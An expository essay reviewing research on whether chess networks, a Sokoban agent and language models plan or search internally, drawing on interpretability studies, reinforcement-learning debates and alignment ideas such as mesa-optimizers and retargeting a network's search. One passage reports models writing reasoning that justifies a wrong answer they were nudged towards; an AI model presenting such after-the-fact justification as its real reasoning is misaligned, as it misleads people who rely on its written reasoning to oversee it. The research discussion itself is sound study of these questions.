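People seldom know how much searching went into a technique they inherited, because nobody recorded the failed attempts. Chess is easier to study. A program can do the searching, a network can learn from the results, and developers can then have the network play without the search program.

### Learning from a search

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, combines a neural network with a hand-written search. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability (the *policy*) and predicts who will win (the *value*). The search uses the policy to choose which moves to explore first and the value to evaluate the positions they lead to. It keeps returning to the moves that look best, and AlphaZero plays the one visited most.

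Training then moves the policy's choices closer to the search's. Suppose the policy gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search follows it up, finds that it wins, and spends 90% of its visits on it. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise the sacrifice's probability in that position and, with luck, in similar ones. AlphaZero trains on self-play, without human games, but its policy always learns from the results of search.

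Vendrov and his critic disagreed about this network in 2022. Vendrov expected that the policy network did not search on its own, though he found the case confusing because it had been trained to imitate a search. The critic thought it was probably the clearest example of a searching network at the time.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the estimates of an entirely separate program, Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The largest transformer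 had 270 million weights in 16 layers.

To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. It still compares about 30 candidates but never works through the opponent's replies. It also cannot have memorized the answers, because almost every game soon reaches positions that are not in the training data. Only 1.33% of the 10,000 test puzzles started from a position the network had trained on.

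The largest transformer reached a grandmaster-level Elo rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. A player rated 400 Elo above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that programs punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings from the two groups may not be comparable.

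They also ran a tournament among the programs themselves:

| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 270 million weights | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | no | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
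| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The last row shows the transformer's teacher, which should take about 91% of the points in games against the transformer. Search adds nearly 700 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy network and over 550 to that of Leela, an open-source program built on the same principles. The comparisons are rough because the programs differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they can use. But none of the networks in the table that learned from a searcher matches a searcher of its own family.

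The transformer receives only the current position, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. It was also slow to finish games it was winning. The training data gave every forced mate a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three scored no higher than a mate in five. The program could start on one mate and switch to another a move later, prolonging the game until it drew or even lost. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule against repetition, and they had Stockfish choose among the top five moves when the transformer gave all of them more than a 99% chance of winning.

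This is a small version of what Soares predicted for systems that don't keep returning to one target. The program had a good next move at every step but still failed to deliver checkmate. However, training data that favoured quicker mates might have fixed this without adding search.

The transformer also inherited more than a human apprentice usually does, because it had scores for about 29 moves per position, including all the bad ones. In a smaller experiment, a network that learned only Stockfish's preferred move solved 65.7% of puzzles, while one that learned the scores of all legal moves solved 83.3%. Ruoss and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the much greater number of scores.

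Networks without search can play better than the 2024 transformer. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) presents networks from the Leela project that were designed to play well rather than to copy a search algorithm faithfully. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these networks beat their own transformers at similar sizes and with less computation. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes another searchless player, trained with Stockfish 17 as the teacher.

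### Finding a future move inside Leela

Playing strength can't show whether a chess network contains only heuristics. A network might play a knight fork because it has calculated the fork's consequences, or because two pieces stand a knight's move from the same empty square. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked inside Leela's policy network to find out. The network has 109 million weights and 15 layers, and it learned from search results produced by an earlier model.

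Leela's design makes this easier because the network keeps a separate list of numbers, called *activations*, for each of the 64 squares and updates all of them in every layer. Researchers can therefore examine what information it holds at a single square, such as h4.

From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning line, the researchers kept the 22,500 or so that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. The rook's move is the third, counting both sides. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

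To test this, the researchers made a copy of each position with a slight change, such as one piece added or removed. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but barely affected the weaker network's. Then they ran Leela on the original position but replaced the activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered copy, a technique called *activation patching*. If this lowers the probability Leela assigns to the right move, the activations for that square carried information it needed to choose that move.

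In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land cut the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle cut the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take 50% down to 37%.

They also traced how the information travels. Transformers move information between squares through attention heads, and each head in Leela has 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible connections. One head in the twelfth layer often carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Cutting this connection reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and had a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads follow the moves of one type of piece. When the third move was a rook move,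 for example, the researchers blocked the information that the rook heads carried out of the rook's future square. Blocking information in this way reduced the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles.

Finally, they trained a *probe*, a simple model that predicts a particular fact from the activations. Given the landing square of the first move, it identified the landing square of the third with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

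Each test covers a weakness in the others. A probe can find information that the network never uses, but patching shows that this information affects the move. Patching alone shows that a square matters, but not what the network stores there. Together, the tests make a strong case that Leela looks ahead in some positions. The researchers picked puzzles that were likely to require looking ahead, so the results don't show how often Leela does it in ordinary games.

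Looking ahead along one line of play is less than search, which compares several lines. A player who has learned the smothered mate as a single technique knows that she gives up her queen, the enemy rook captures it and blocks in its own king, and her knight gives mate. She can picture the knight's final square before she moves the queen, but she may not have considered any other plan. Jenner and colleagues tested only for the line that Leela went on to play, and they list as a limitation that they didn't check whether the network compares it with alternatives.

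### Two lines at once, and a missed mate

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, took up that question with 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good and Leela gave each a probability near one half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This would be expected if Leela judged each first move partly by where it leads. But Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching, in which Leela has learned a separate pattern for each first move and chooses the one that fits better.

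Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was faint. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had singled out responded to similar sequences of captures whether they came at the start of a line or later, which suggests a reusable mechanism instead of a separate rule for each depth. But the head's importance varied with the type of position and was greatest when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. The head also mattered more in puzzles that ended in mate.

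Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network by breaking its computation into thousands of *features*, patterns of activity that often have a recognizable meaning, such as "an enemy rook defends this square". For the two moves the network rated highest in a position, they listed the 100 features that influenced each move most. The average overlap was 7.05%, equivalent to about 13 shared features. The features that influenced one move also affected each other much more than they affected the features that influenced the other move. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network reasons about candidate moves in parallel.

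Some of this separation comes from the design. The network scores each move using only its starting and landing squares, so information about different moves tends to collect in different places. The design also guarantees that a move is selected, because the network scores every legal move and the program plays the one with the highest score. The look-ahead studies show that some of these scores also depend on later moves. They don't show that the network returns to a promising line to examine it more closely, as Stockfish would.

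In one position, the newer network gave a probability of only 28.8% to a queen move that was immediate checkmate, and 35.8% to a pawn capture. When Lin and colleagues removed a white pawn that had nothing to do with the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. Even the simplest search, which tries every legal move and checks whether the game is over, would have found the mate in both positions.

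Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that such lapses are common and traced a likely cause. They worked out which move the older Leela network would play if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, a middle or late layer ranked the right move first, but the final output did not. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them, and still found look-ahead. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that Leela solved.

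The last layers seem to override the look-ahead with a preference for safe play. The right line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela chose a quiet move in 68.3%. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment led Leela to solve 519 that it had missed before, but also to fail 129 that it had got right.

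The search that taught Leela makes almost none of these mistakes, favouring the right move in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles when Sandmann and colleagues ran it on them. The preference for safety is probably a rule that worked well in the positions Leela met in training, and that the network also applies to rare positions where it is wrong. The late layers still improve play overall, since the full network has a rating of 2268, against about 1670 when moves are chosen from the layer just before the last.

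Leela has learned some look-ahead, but its heuristics sometimes override the result, so it is neither purely heuristic nor a search that always determines the move. This would complicate Wentworth's proposal to retarget a network's search, because the heuristics might still determine what the network does.

### Planning without a teacher

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and one careless push can make a level impossible. The puzzles in these studies have four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 floor.

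In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues built a network called DRC for such games. Its usual version has three layers, which run three times before each move, and it keeps its activations from one move to the next. It learns from reward alone. In the version Taufeeque's team trained, the agent loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking it off, and gains 10 for finishing. Its training includes no solved puzzles, and its designers give it no simulator for trying out moves. Yet Guez and colleagues found that it solved more levels when it had extra time at the start of a level, which suggested that it was planning.

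Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in an agent's activations. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They trained probes on the activations at each square to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto that square, if at all, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board.

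These predictions form routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. The routes grow over the first few steps, both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the agent first forms a direct route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one.

The researchers then altered the agent's plans in levels designed with a long route and a short one, which the agent would normally take. They changed its activations to represent, in effect, "never step here" along the short route and "go this way" at the start of the long one. Depending on which layer they changed, the agent finished the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases. Random changes of similar size succeeded in about 30%. Redirecting a box was harder. Those changes succeeded in 56%, 73% and 81% of cases in the three layers, compared with at most 32% for random changes. After a successful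 change, the arrows often showed a new plan along the long route.

When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, its plans came to predict its later behaviour more accurately. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

A second group, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), tested the same type of network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, using both difficult standard levels and simple handmade ones. Their probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy. Their edits to the box plan produced the intended push about 49% of the time on average, or 82.5% when they tried all the alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without getting the box stuck. Often the agent formed a better plan and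 returned to it as soon as they stopped editing.

Six extra thinking steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. In the levels that the agent solved only with this extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have the time. The agent had also learned to gain thinking time by sometimes walking in a small circle without touching a box, even though each step lowered its score. Most of these circles came in the first five steps of a level, and the agent's plan improved faster during them than at comparable moments. Giving the agent six penalty-free thinking steps eliminated about 75% of the early circles.

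### Is the Sokoban agent searching?

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching for one, which involves comparing several plans. They found no estimates within the agent of how good each plan was and concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search.

Later work from the same organisation, FAR.AI, largely reversed that conclusion. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* derives the procedure from the network's weights instead of relying on probes. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 grids of numbers, laid out like the board. In 59 of the 96 grids, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will move off it in a certain direction. Erasing what these grids had carried over from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%.

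The agent builds a plan roughly as follows:

- It marks short pieces of path next to the boxes, the targets and itself.
- It extends the pieces one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and prefers to go straight on unless something is in the way.
- Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so that another route can take its place.
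- If two routes start from the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

When the researchers cut the connections responsible for the last step, both routes stayed active. The researchers found the same main parts in four other separately trained networks.

If pieces of plans can count as candidates, this is internal search. The agent generates these pieces, discards those that run into obstacles, and selects among the rest. The agent may still not meet the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer, which requires an explicitly represented objective. The paper treats the numbers in the grids as something like value estimates, but they don't measure a route's length, even though the agent loses points for every step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of that route meet sooner. The researchers used this quirk to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

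### With and without something to inherit

Leela learned from a searcher's conclusions and came to do some look-ahead itself. This counts against the hope that a network with good examples to copy won't need to work anything out. When positions vary enough, one way to predict what a search will conclude is to do part of that search. Hubinger and colleagues expected something similar of networks that learn to predict people. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates may also look ahead, because it resembles Leela in design and strength, but they didn't test this.

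The chess results don't show that copying a searcher always produces look-ahead. Leela plays many positions without looking ahead, and even its look-ahead might consist partly of stored combinations like the smothered mate. With 15 layers per move, it also can't follow a search through thousands of positions, except where the results fall into patterns it can learn. So the networks don't seem to meet Foster and colleagues' condition that a learner must be able to represent what the expert does, which may be why they remain weaker than the searchers they copy.

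In Sokoban the agent had no solutions to copy, and it learned to plan. The puzzle favours planning in several ways. A program generates the levels, 900,000 in the training set used by Taufeeque and colleagues, so remembering routes doesn't help the agent much. A greedy push can make a level unsolvable, so it helps to work out the whole route first. The rules are the same in every level, and one procedure for extending paths works on all of them. Sokoban seems close to the randomized mazes that Vendrov had counted as an exception.

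These studies are not enough to conclude that learning from reward produces planners and learning from examples produces imitators, because the two cases also differ in the game, the size of the network and its design. The Sokoban agent can keep working on a plan from one move to the next, whereas Leela's policy network starts over in every position and can't spend longer on a hard one. A fairer test, which none of these studies ran, would train two copies of the same network on the same Sokoban levels, one on solutions from a planning program and the other from reward. The copy that learned from solutions might well acquire the same path-extending procedure, since it is a compact way to predict where the boxes will go.

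The two networks also differ in where the search took place. For the chess transformer, most of it happened in Stockfish before training. The Sokoban agent learned a planning procedure through trial and error during training, and it uses that procedure to find a new plan for each level. If someone changes the level, the agent has no stored conclusions like Stockfish's to fall back on, but it can plan again. Bush and colleagues saw it adjust its plans when walls appeared or disappeared partway through a level, which never happened in training.

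### Beyond the board

The Sokoban procedure works on some boards larger than those in training. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final part of the network, which accepted only one board size, and the agent then solved 64 of 484 levels that were both taller and wider than the training boards. On simple zigzag corridors, it succeeded on boards up to 15 by 15 but failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however much time it had to compute. The later team got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by making the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong. This suggests that the signal fades over long routes and that the procedure is more general than the trained agent's performance indicates.

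Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a DRC agent that played a small version of Pac-Man, and in a more ordinary type of network that played Sokoban. They left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. In chess and Sokoban, the player sees the entire situation and chooses from a short list of legal moves, and the rules never change. Someone repairing an old house can't see inside the walls, has no list of possible actions, and may have to take something apart to discover what it does. Planning is harder there, and a plan may be less useful if the first hour's work is likely to overturn it.

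The board also makes these methods easier to apply. Jenner and colleagues knew that if Leela's computation involved a rook on h4, the evidence would probably be at h4, and both Sokoban teams could examine one square at a time. They also knew the best continuation in advance, so they could check whether the network represented it. A network that writes an essay or a computer program has no squares corresponding to its future steps, and there are usually many good ways to continue.

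## Language models trained on human writing

A language model learns from a large share of everything people have written, so it resembles a person who inherits a culture much more closely than the chess and Sokoban networks do, which each learned a single game. Developers first train the model to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in human text. This stage, called *pretraining*, produces a *base model*. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems.

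### A proof and a notebook

Much of the text is finished work, such as proofs, recipes and computer programs. Some of it also records how people reached their results, as in drafts, worked solutions and long threads in which programmers hunt for a bug.

A chessboard with two opposite corners cut off has 62 squares, but 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can't cover it. The textbook proof takes a few lines. Each domino covers one black square and one white one, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 30 squares of that colour and 32 of the other.

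Someone who doesn't know this proof would record failed attempts in her notebook. She might lay dominoes row by row and end up with two squares she can't cover, then start again from the middle, and then in a spiral, with two squares left over each time. When she compared her failures, she might see that the leftover squares were always white, and only then count the colours.

A network that learns to continue the textbook can pick up the colouring technique and apply it to other boards. The notebook contains a more general method for when no known technique works, which is to keep the failed attempts and look for what they have in common.

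A network also needs different abilities to predict the two texts. Each step in the notebook follows from something already on the page, but the textbook introduces the idea of looking at colours without showing the search that produced it, because the author left that out. To predict that line, a network must either have stored the trick or work it out internally. Training on finished work may therefore encourage memorization or internal search, while training on a record of failed attempts encourages search in writing.

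Some evidence suggests that records of search matter. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes work by Gandhi and colleagues on four habits that helped models improve in later training: checking results, backing up from dead ends, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Models that lacked these habits improved less under the same training, and extra pretraining on text rich in them made the later gains much larger. This suggests that models can inherit ways of searching as well as results, though it isn't a direct comparison of proofs with notebooks.

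### Libraries or reasoners

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, argue that language models are *cultural technologies*, like writing, print and libraries, and should not be treated as individual agents. A cultural technology passes on what people have found out. Finding things out requires contact with the world, which can show that a belief is wrong, and nothing in the training of these models was designed for that. They accept that imitation can produce some novelty. For example, someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. But they reserve the word "innovation" for solutions to problems unlike the known cases.

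Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, extend the comparison to markets and bureaucracies, which condense the knowledge of many people into a price or a statistic. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants. Farrell and colleagues don't expect more data and computing power to turn large models into agents. *AI as Social Technology* restates this view, calling it a "category error" to see them as self-motivated agents in the making.

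If this is right, it strongly supports the objection from culture, because people did the searching and the model only passes on the results. Yiu and colleagues tested a prediction of this view. In one problem, they asked participants to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The ruler is associated with the compass but doesn't help draw a circle, while the teapot's round bottom can be traced. In a separate imitation task, participants chose the object that went best with the compass. Each score below is an average over many such problems.

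| | Chose the associated object (imitation) | Chose the useful object (innovation) |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Guessing would score 33%. GPT-4 came close to people at imitation but did worse than even the children at innovation. In related experiments, four-year-olds tried blocks and worked out which ones made a machine light up. Language models given the children's observations in words did not find the rule.

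Those models are now out of date. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, wrote 20 new problems of the same kind, so that models could not have seen the answers, and added a second tempting but useless object to each. GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 percentage points below 100 British adults when it had to answer at once. When it could reason in writing first, it scored 85%, less than one point below the adults. Gjerde and colleagues noted that in the 2023 results GPT-4 was closer to the children than the children were to the adults, although Yiu and colleagues did not conclude that children struggle to innovate.

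The prompt that closed the gap told GPT-4o to "evaluate the suitability of each object separately" and then choose. These instructions describe an external search over candidates that were already supplied. The result is evidence against the claim that text alone can't teach this kind of innovation, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o can search internally.

*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, and models do less well on it. A model must choose a suitable object and identify both the part that does the job and the physical property that makes it work. Ten models, including some from the GPT-5 family, often chose a plausible object, but performance fell by more than 60% when they also had to get these details right. Written reasoning helped little. Models that were better at logical reasoning were not reliably better at finding new uses, and Qwen3-32B, a much smaller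 model, beat the GPT-5 family at this. So although models have now proved new theorems, they won't necessarily be good at other kinds of novelty.

Gjerde and colleagues think their problems require reasoning, because a solver has to break objects down into properties, such as weight and flatness, and work out which ones matter. Another reply is that a language model connected to a computer can run a program, read the error message and change the program, which a library can't do. Defenders of the cultural view could answer that the computer supplies the contact with the world. They had already made an exception for systems that learn by acting and seeing what happens, which they considered closer to truth-seeking. Developers now routinely train language models this way after pretraining, so the exception covers much of what current models learn.

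### Where a language model can search

A language model can search in three places:

- **Inside one pass.** The network produces each token in a single pass through its layers. If it compares candidates during that pass, the comparison exists only in its activations, where nobody can simply read it.
- **In written reasoning.** The model can try out ideas on the page, and the text carries them from one pass to the next.
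- **Across sampled attempts.** Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce many different answers. Developers can collect a hundred and keep one that passes a test. The test does the selecting, and the model need not compare anything.

Search is internal only if it happens within a single pass, but written search can be misleading. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. The model must have been leaning towards that answer before it wrote the reasoning, so text that looks like a search may instead justify an answer the model had already chosen.

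### Choosing the rhyme before the line

The best-known evidence of planning inside a language model comes from poetry. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers broke its activations down into features, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model identified possible rhymes in advance, rather than improvising until the last word and only then finding one.

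The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, and the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green", although this didn't rhyme. Across 25 other poems, adding a planned word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The "rabbit" feature also helped produce the word "like" earlier in the line, which set up the comparison with a rabbit. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

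This looks like a very small internal search. The network has two candidate words that fit the sound, and the meaning of the line can help decide between them. But the network may only recall two suitable words and favour the stronger one, without comparing the lines they would lead to.

Maar and colleagues looked for the same thing in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They computed the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added this difference at a single token near the end of the first line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", one model normally wrote about soaring "where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "bathed in a golden light" instead. They also removed the first line and the final word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. It chose a word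 with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line must have been leading up to the rhyme. They conclude that such planning is universal, though weaker in small models.

For most of these models, though, the intervention worked well only on the last word of the first line. That word determines the rhyme, so changing its activations may have much the same effect as changing the word. To check whether this explained the result, Ma and Rui (2026) also tested the line break in *Where's the Plan?*. In the larger models, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme there. But replacing the activations at the line break changed the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which kept using the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui also found that in ordinary prose, a probe predicted the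 token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard, counting a representation as a plan only if it causes the later word and also shapes the words before it. They first tested models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model must already represent "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a", while the model with 14 billion weights got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Strengthening the features for the planned noun made models choose "an" more often, so the plan affected the choice of article.

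In couplets, the same models often settled on a rhyme early but rarely wrote towards it. Steering the larger models to a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, but the words they wrote before it made that rhyme no more likely than the original words did. Near the end of the line, the models usually retrieved the rhyme sound from earlier in the text. This may be compatible with Maar and colleagues' findings, since a model can set up a rhyme with a phrase like "in a golden" by planning only a few words ahead. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and Watts (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights, improvised on the poetry task where Claude had planned. On programming problems, it switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

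Some language models plan within a forward pass, but the evidence so far covers only planning for a word or short phrase, and different models solve the same task differently. Planning seems to increase with model size, and the open models in these studies are much smaller than the best current ones. Comparing two ways of reorganizing a company is much more complex than choosing the word "rabbit", and none of these experiments shows that larger models can make such a comparison without writing anything down.

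Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining puts little pressure on models to plan. When a model predicts "a" where the text has "an", training penalizes the mistake and then supplies the correct word, so the model never has to finish a sentence it began badly. Models trained to continue from their own output may face more pressure to plan, just as an apprentice potter learns things from her own leaning pots that she can't learn from films of a master.

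### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning after pretraining puts models in that position. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, and an automatic check marks each final answer right or wrong. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. The parallel with inheritance is looser here, because the model now keeps what works in its own practice, as the students did with their wheels. But unlike the Sokoban agent, which started from nothing, the model still starts from what people wrote.

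Researchers disagree about whether this practice creates abilities or draws out ones that the base model already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after the practice using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

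For example, suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. It will solve about two of them with one attempt at each, and about 92 with 128 attempts at each. If training then leaves it able to solve 60 of the problems every time and the other 40 never, it will solve 60 with one attempt at each, and still 60 with 128.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models could already produce the reasoning seen in the trained models. On this account, practice makes a model more reliable at what it has inherited. They also found that models could inherit new patterns of reasoning by learning from a stronger model's outputs.

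One objection is that a base model may sometimes reach the right answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds that reinforcement learning then helps at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand and found that their base model reasoned soundly at least once on 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems it solved. This suggests that the model didn't solve those problems by luck alone, but the sample is small.

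Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, looked for the same pattern in tasks where luck should matter less, because the model has to use tools over several turns and the benchmarks check its intermediate actions. They compared 14 base models with the finished versions that their developers released, with the extended reasoning mode switched off. Given 128 attempts at each task in a simulated online shop, the base version of Gemma-4-31B solved over 85% of tasks at least once, while the finished version solved only 56%. However, the finished version solved 26% of tasks on every attempt, up from 0% for the base version. The developers hadn't fully disclosed their training methods, so reinforcement learning may be only part of the cause of these differences.

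The best evidence that practice can create something new comes from controlled tasks. Qu describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who taught models individual operations but never showed them two combined. Reinforcement learning taught the models to combine them, and the skill carried over to new settings. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) questions such reports because the training designs guide models towards known kinds of solution. But human apprenticeships also guide learners towards known kinds of solution, and apprentices still acquire new skills.

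Part of the dispute is about what it means for a model to "already" have an ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes that training merely draws out an ability if it makes behaviour that was already within practical reach more reliable, and creates one if it extends that reach. Whether a model already had an ability then depends on how many attempts count as practical. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually produce a correct proof, but this doesn't mean that a random typist can do mathematics.

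Practical reach also limits what training can do. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving a problem and gets 16 attempts, the chance that it produces any success to learn from is only 0.016%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such problems need outside structure before a model can learn from rewards. Qu's experiments with three small models support this view. Models that could reliably carry out every step still failed to learn the whole task if they never happened to complete it during training. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough to get them started.

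This makes the two sides easier to reconcile. Practice mainly makes a base model succeed more often at tasks it can already do sometimes. If the model has the pieces but almost never puts them together, practice can teach it a new combination, provided something makes the first successes possible. If it lacks the pieces, it needs more teaching.

Neither side's evidence settles whether the trained model searches internally. If reinforcement learning brings out a habit of backing up from dead ends, the model may search more than before, but in the text it writes. Training can also replace search. When a model learns to solve in one attempt a problem that used to take it fifty, it made those fifty attempts during training, and its weights store the result, much as AlphaZero's policy network stores the results of its search program.

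### Long tasks

Qian and colleagues note that recent models can complete tasks involving hundreds of actions. This does not necessarily show that the networks plan internally, even when combined with Soares's argument that success at long tasks goes with wanting. Agents built on these models write out plans, run commands, read the results and try again, and these steps alone can greatly improve their performance.

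Suppose a task has 100 steps, and the model's first idea at each step is right 90% of the time. Without a way to correct mistakes, it will complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If a reliable test catches each mistake, and the model gets up to three independent tries at each step, it will succeed about 90% of the time. The model only has to produce a reasonable idea and respond to the test result, which doesn't require comparing anything within a pass.

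Success on a long task shows that the agent as a whole can get around obstacles, which is enough for wanting in Soares's behavioural sense, but not that any search happened inside the network. Much of the search seems to happen in the text the model writes, since one pass through the network allows little serial computation and developers often add more by having models write at greater length.

Success at a long task would be better evidence of internal search if the agent couldn't undo its mistakes. A coding agent can rerun the tests after a bad change, but an agent that sends a letter to a customer can't take it back. If an agent did well at many unfamiliar tasks with irreversible steps, without writing out its options or getting a second attempt, retries could not explain its success. Researchers would still need to intervene on its activations, as they did with the rhymes, to tell whether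 it had compared plans internally or made a very good first guess.

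## New mathematics from AI in 2026

A model's training data can't contain the solution to a problem nobody has solved, so open problems in mathematics test whether systems that start from human work can go beyond it. AI systems solved many of these problems in 2026, and three of the results show what the systems inherited from people and what they added.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*, because most points have four neighbours.

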